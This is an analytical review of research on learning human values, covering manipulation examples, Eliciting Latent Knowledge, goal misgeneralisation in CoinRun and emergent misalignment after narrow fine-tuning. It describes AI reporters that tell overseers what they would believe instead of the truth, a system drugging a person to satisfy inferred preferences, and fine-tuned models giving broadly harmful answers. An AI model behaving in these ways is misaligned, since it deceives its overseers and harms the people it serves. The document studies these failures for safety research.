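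Behaviour becomes even less reliable as evidence once a system can influence it. Suppose a system could either help Nora quit, which is difficult and worth 1 unit to her, or give her a drug that makes her spend her days pressing a button. If pressing the button has become what she truly wants, the result is worth 100 units; otherwise it is worth nothing. If the system assigns a 5 per cent probability to this being what she truly wants, the drug has an expected value of 5 units, so a system that maximises expected value will give her the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann propose identifying such manipulation by its high regret under the person's real reward function. This defines the harm clearly, but a learner can apply the definition only if it has already determined which reward function is the real one.

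Pretrained language models offer a more practical answer. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, so a short instruction may be enough to make a model trained on it follow ordinary judgements of what Nora wants. This is consistent with the theorem, because the normative assumptions come from the people who wrote the text and from the instruction to trust them.

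In principle, though, writing is behaviour too, so it has the same problem. A degenerate pair fits Nora's sentence "I wish I could quit" as easily as it fits her smoking. To treat the sentence as a sign of what she wants, we have to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. People's judgements also vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. And a system that learns how people judge what someone wants may end up aiming to satisfy those judgements rather than what the person wants.

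### What gets a good label

The same danger arises when people label examples directly. A learner trained on labels can aim at "what is good" or at "what gets a good label". The second fits the labels at least as well, because it describes the process that produced them.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it in place. The predictor's internal calculations would reflect the theft, so the researchers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

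At least two kinds of reporter do well on these cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the vault into human terms and reports what is in the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need an accurate report.

Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. Suppose people mislabel 1 per cent of 10,000 examples, in ways that a good model of people could predict. Under the direct translator, these mistakes are noise, and encoding them takes about 0.08 bits per label, or roughly 800 bits in all. The human simulator could therefore take up to about 800 more bits to describe and still give the shorter total description. Doubling the number of examples doubles this advantage. Careful labelling can remove it, but then the two reporters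 fit the labels equally well and the choice between them depends on the learner's inductive bias.

That bias could favour either translation or human simulation. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translation is the natural way to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But the translation may be very long if the predictor's world model is enormous and unlike ours, while the length of a human simulator depends mainly on how people think.

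One way to favour the translator over the human simulator is to penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's calculation, because the human simulator needs the finished video. But if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, the predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen. Another way is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many similar situations, though a bad reporter might learn to keep its story consistent. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a proposal to reward more variable answers fails because a human simulator could choose at random among the stories a person would believe.

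These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, not that they usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, and they describe their argument against consistency checks as far from watertight.

### The next candidate in line

Armstrong has a more hopeful conjecture about the happy videos, though he doesn't prove it either. In the AXRP interview, he suggests that the unwanted goal fits best but may be relatively easy to rule out, at least if the world doesn't change too much. He thinks the next strongest candidate might then be close to what people want. If so, engineers could define human happiness largely by giving examples of it.

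The conjecture requires the intended goal to be the second simplest, so it isn't enough for that goal to be much simpler than one about share prices. According to *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve*, the human simulator is one of several wrong reporters that could fit the training set perfectly. Several unwanted goals could likewise fit the happy videos, such as "make people look happy", "make people say they are happy" and "make reviewers believe that people are happy". Suppose five unwanted goals are each 4 bits shorter than the intended one. Excluding one leaves four, each with 16 times the intended goal's weight, so the intended goal has only 1/65 of the remaining weight, or about 1.5 per cent.

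Engineers could try to exclude all these goals at once. Armstrong suggests looking for a formal definition of wireheading, in which a system secures its reward signal without achieving what the signal was meant to measure. A rule against goals that concern only the video feed would still allow goals about what reviewers believe, because reviewers are real people outside the feed. A rule against every goal that concerns people's states of mind would exclude those goals, but it would also exclude the goal of making people happy.

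## Which candidate trained models choose

Experiments can show where the intended goal ranks among the other candidates. Researchers train a model on data that fit several candidates, then test it on cases where those candidates call for different behavior. If repeated runs or differently designed models learn the same candidate, the inductive bias concentrates probability on that candidate, and the test cases also show whether it is the intended one.

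### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. They found it in four tasks.

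| Task | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
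| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In each task, agents trained from different random starting points behaved the same way, and in three of the tasks their choice was wrong. In the maze with a line, "yellow things" and "lines" fit the training equally well, and only the designer could say which was intended.

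Naming an agent's goal from its behaviour raises the same problem as naming Nora's. A CoinRun agent that moves right might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "go right" as the explanation. They also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned a direction as a substitute for the coin, while the part that estimates future reward had learned a location.

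When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin much more often. Those levels provided evidence against "go right", which no number of ordinary levels could do. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level. Agents in the cheese maze needed more variation, and continued to rely partly on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. In all these cases, the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

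### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitutes that were easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they used simpler features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had already shown how strong the preference for simpler features can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their data sets, each feature alone was enough to sort the examples into two classes, but some features were simpler than others. The simplest kind needs only a single threshold to separate the classes. Along the other features, the classes alternate in bands, so a feature with five bands needs four thresholds.

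To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that it no longer predicted the class. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the simple feature, but its performance did not change when they shuffled all the complex features together, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones perfectly, so the networks could learn all the features.

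The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs. A network like this also stays just as confident when all the complex features contradict the simple one, so a system that asked for help only when it was unsure would not ask for help in that situation.

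Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it gave at most 95 per cent accuracy while each complex feature still gave 100 per cent. The networks used the simple feature anyway. They scored between 98 and almost 100 per cent on the training examples but only about 95 per cent on new ones, so they had apparently memorised the training examples that the simple feature got wrong.

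This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks learn whichever rule gives the shortest total description. For one example in ten, the unreliable feature left both labels equally likely, which adds an average of a tenth of a bit per example to the description. Over 10,000 examples that comes to 1,000 bits, which should be enough to encode a few more thresholds. Marty and colleagues did see networks move to a more complex feature as the data grew, so the bias toward simpler features can be overcome. But training by small steps can settle on whatever rule it finds first, and may never reach one with a shorter total description.

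"Simple" can have an exact meaning here because these data sets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Training for the second candidate

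Armstrong conjectured that once engineers exclude the strongest unwanted goal, the next candidate may be close to what people want. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) comes close to testing this in classifiers with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled examples, but the heads must also make different predictions on unlabelled examples where the features vary separately. A person then labels a few examples on which the heads disagree, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

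Rewarding disagreement as such would not work well, because a head could simply reverse every answer of the other on the unlabelled examples while using the same feature. DivDis instead penalises the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other:

$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If two heads each answer "yes" half the time, their predictions have 1 bit of mutual information whether they always agree or always disagree. The mutual information is zero only when the predictions are independent.

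In one test, the training photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. The researchers then measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two networks trained separately, without the penalty, scored 34.8 per cent. Picking the better of the two raised the score only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent. With four labels from the new setting, it also did better than two other methods with 128. In another test, which used the images that paired digits with photographs of vehicles, standard methods recognised the vehicle no better than chance once the pairing was random, while DivDis got more than 75 per cent right.

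These results support Armstrong's conjecture in cases with two obvious features. But Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that success depended heavily on the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the two features were unrelated in that data, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as they became more related.

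The formula shows why. If the bird and the background disagree in only 10 per cent of the unlabelled photographs, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier share about 0.53 bits of information, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the correct pair. At 50 per cent they share no information, and the penalty for the correct pair is zero. A rival method rewards disagreement instead, and works best when the two features always conflict.

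Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. By changing the unlabelled data, they could make one architecture succeed while another did no better than guessing, or reverse the result. Training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. So the method produces a second candidate, but the model's inductive bias still strongly influences which candidate it is.

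### Happy faces and a second look at CoinRun

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned the happy videos into a test. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, the labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with "SAD". A method also gets unlabelled images, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". The method has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text. Neither counts as the correct one, because an engineer might have wanted a system that reads text.

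A method is better if it needs fewer mismatched images. The best reported result was 92.5 per cent accuracy when a tenth of the unlabelled images were mismatched, which is good for a proportion where DivDis tends to struggle. Largely random behaviour can score 75 per cent on the same scale.

As with Armstrong's double digits, the labelled images also fit a "both" rule and an "either" rule for combining the face and the word. DivDis can discourage these rules by penalising a head whose share of "happy" answers differs from the share in the labelled data. If half the labelled images are happy and all four combinations are equally common in the unlabelled images, the "both" rule classifies 25 per cent of the unlabelled images as happy and the "either" rule 75 per cent. The penalty relies on the designers' assumption that happiness is equally common in the labelled and unlabelled images. Nothing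 in the images guarantees this, and such an assumption is harder to justify for a value such as liberty.

A reader of the benchmark asked how to stop people from cropping the images and training on the words and faces separately. The reply was that doing so would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. Another reader objected that engineers building a safe product should use such knowledge. Both points are right, but the hardest cases for values are those where nobody has thought of the feature yet.

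In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same approach to the game. Their agent recorded images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. A proprietary algorithm then compared these images with the training levels and produced two possible reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. They tested four agents on 50,000 new levels.

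| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two rewards | 65.42% |
| Maximises the reward that a person picked | 71.70% |

The standard agent did slightly better than random movement, perhaps only because it avoided monsters and got stuck less often. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind the agent, while the agent with the chosen reward went back for the coin.

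The person only chose between two pictures, which is one bit of information. This fits the earlier point that a few answers can be enough to choose among many candidates once a system can describe them. Even the average of the two rewards was better than committing to the wrong one. But the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, overstates the result, because the agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The comparison with standard training is also uneven, since only the new agents trained on levels with moved coins. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it found two rewards that people happened to recognise.

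### Narrow training that spreads

Language models start from a much richer set of concepts than game agents because they first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text. Developers then train them further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming answers that contained security flaws and found by accident that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the discovery was published had not expected it, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner, Soligo and colleagues.

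Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Harmless training data have also produced it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where the examples only expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

If every training example gives bad medical advice, at least two candidates fit: "give harmful answers about medicine and otherwise behave as before" and "give harmful answers". A simplicity prior favours the general rule, because the narrow one has to specify where it applies. The same penalty for extra conditions made Filan's reversed bank balance harmless, but here it removes a limit the engineers would have wanted to keep.

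According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that a generally misaligned solution consistently fits the narrow data better than a narrowly misaligned one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, by Soligo's measures of efficiency and stability, the general solution was also much easier to reach.

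Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model would learn a narrower solution if they varied how the learning rate, the size of each training step, rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several such schedules. If any schedule had led to a narrower solution, some runs would have fitted the financial data at least as well as others but given less harmful answers to other questions. The apparent cases of this shrank steadily as the researchers tested more answers, which suggests that they were noise. In most of their experiments, a model that fitted the narrow data more closely also behaved worse on other questions.

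Repeated training therefore gave much the same outcome, as it had in CoinRun. However, the search covered one model and one data set, and changed only the schedule. Narrow solutions seem to exist, since Soligo and colleagues compared them with general ones, but ordinary training tends not to produce them.

Some of the spread may not come from learning a harmful rule. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Good chemistry answers don't obviously teach malice, so a likely explanation is that any further training can partly overwrite a model's earlier safety training. Researchers therefore need to compare harmful data with harmless data of the same kind before they treat the whole effect as a choice between candidates.

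### How general the general rule is

"Give harmful answers" is too simple a description of what these models learn. Zhang and colleagues report large differences between questions, and in one set of results average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. Li and colleagues argue that much of this variation is predictable before the harmful training begins.

Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its representation of each question was from the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Answers to questions closer to the training data tended to score higher, with an average rank correlation between distance and score of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set. The same models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07).

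The figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer with the best correlation. For the three sets of bad advice, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful reply. This does not explain the result for insecure code, where they found no strong link between closeness and open-endedness. Many layers also gave similar correlations, so the general pattern looks sound.

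A new situation can be close to the training examples in ways that have no moral importance. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that gave the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as ordinary advice about programming. Misalignment was 52.5 per cent lower on average when the examples looked like code. The test questions were in ordinary language, so the advice format was closer to them. A model trained on these data extends a harmful tendency to new questions partly according to their form, as the CoinRun agents extended their goal according to direction.

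In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues compared models that had become misaligned after training on different data sets. For each model, they identified the direction in its internal activity associated with misaligned answers. These directions were very similar, with most pairs having a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This looked like strong evidence that training converges on one general concept of misbehaviour.

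Li and colleagues found the same agreement between directions from data sets of similar format, such as medical and financial advice (cosine 0.77), but not between those from medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.3 per cent. Training thus repeatedly leads to the same solution when the data are similar, but can lead to a different one when the format changes.

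A model's choice can be unstable even on a single question. Li and colleagues added random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of eight questions without changing their meaning. The evilness scores for a typical question varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance from the training data could not predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the models' scores on other questions predicted some of them. Two versions of the same question can therefore get answers that fit different candidates, so a list of candidates that each give one answer per situation describes such a model only roughly.

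### Human concepts as the simple ones

Defenders of simplicity can reasonably reply that the networks in the game and image experiments started with almost no knowledge of people, so direction was simpler for them than coins, and digits were simpler than trucks. A language model has already learned concepts such as helpfulness and honesty from human writing, so a short description may be enough to pick them out.

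One version of this reply treats a language model as inferring what kind of person is speaking. Suppose that 98.9 per cent of speakers in the training text are careful, 1 per cent are malicious about everything, and 0.1 per cent are malicious only about medicine. Careful speakers give harmful medical advice once in a thousand answers, and both malicious kinds always do. After two harmful medical answers, the speaker is almost certainly not careful, and the probability that they are malicious about everything is about 91 per cent. Further harmful medical answers cannot change the ten-to-one ratio between the probabilities of the two malicious kinds.

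This explains the spread better than a count of bits does, because it also explains where the odds come from. A villain who behaves badly in only one narrow way is improbable because people seldom write about one. If writers tend to give unpleasant characters unpopular tastes, this may also explain why odd tastes can lead to generally worse behaviour. In other work, on what they call weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues likewise found that narrow behaviour in fine-tuning data can lead to much broader behaviour.

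There is some direct evidence that pretraining affects the outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the original models, which had only learned to predict text. On the two larger sets of questions, the original and fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30, so the original scores accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in the later ones. A model's representation of a question before fine-tuning accounted for more, between 20 and 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data must matter too, since otherwise different data sets would have produced nearly the same results.

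Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning simply switches a model to an evil character. They compared four fine-tuned models with unmodified versions instructed to act evil. All four fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil answers. The instructed models gave more evil answers overall, but with no consistent link to distance. Their correlations averaged −0.08, with two strong ones in opposite directions (−0.66 and 0.69). The model at −0.66 behaved much as it did after fine-tuning, but results from the other three are evidence against a complete switch of character. The results are compatible with a partial switch that is strongest on questions like those in the training data.

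The reply about human text has some support, but it gives its defenders less reason than they need to expect that a model will choose the right candidate. Human writing contains malice and flattery as well as kindness, so pretraining makes all of them easy to describe. This is still an improvement on an agent that runs to the right, because engineers can guess in advance that a model might become malicious or flattering and test for it. But a model with a compact concept of malice can also become malicious after training on a few thousand bad answers about something else, which could not happen to a network without the concept.

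If harmful behaviour spreads because general rules are simpler than narrow ones, good behaviour might spread for the same reason. A model trained to be honest about medicine could also become honest about money, since "be honest" is shorter than "be honest about medicine". The experiments on emergent misalignment do not settle this, because they start with models that developers have already trained to be helpful and harmless. Such models can get much worse but have little room to improve, as the upvoted chemistry answers showed. A fairer test would start with models that have only learned to predict text, train some on good answers in one field and others on bad answers in that field, and compare how far each kind of behaviour spreads.
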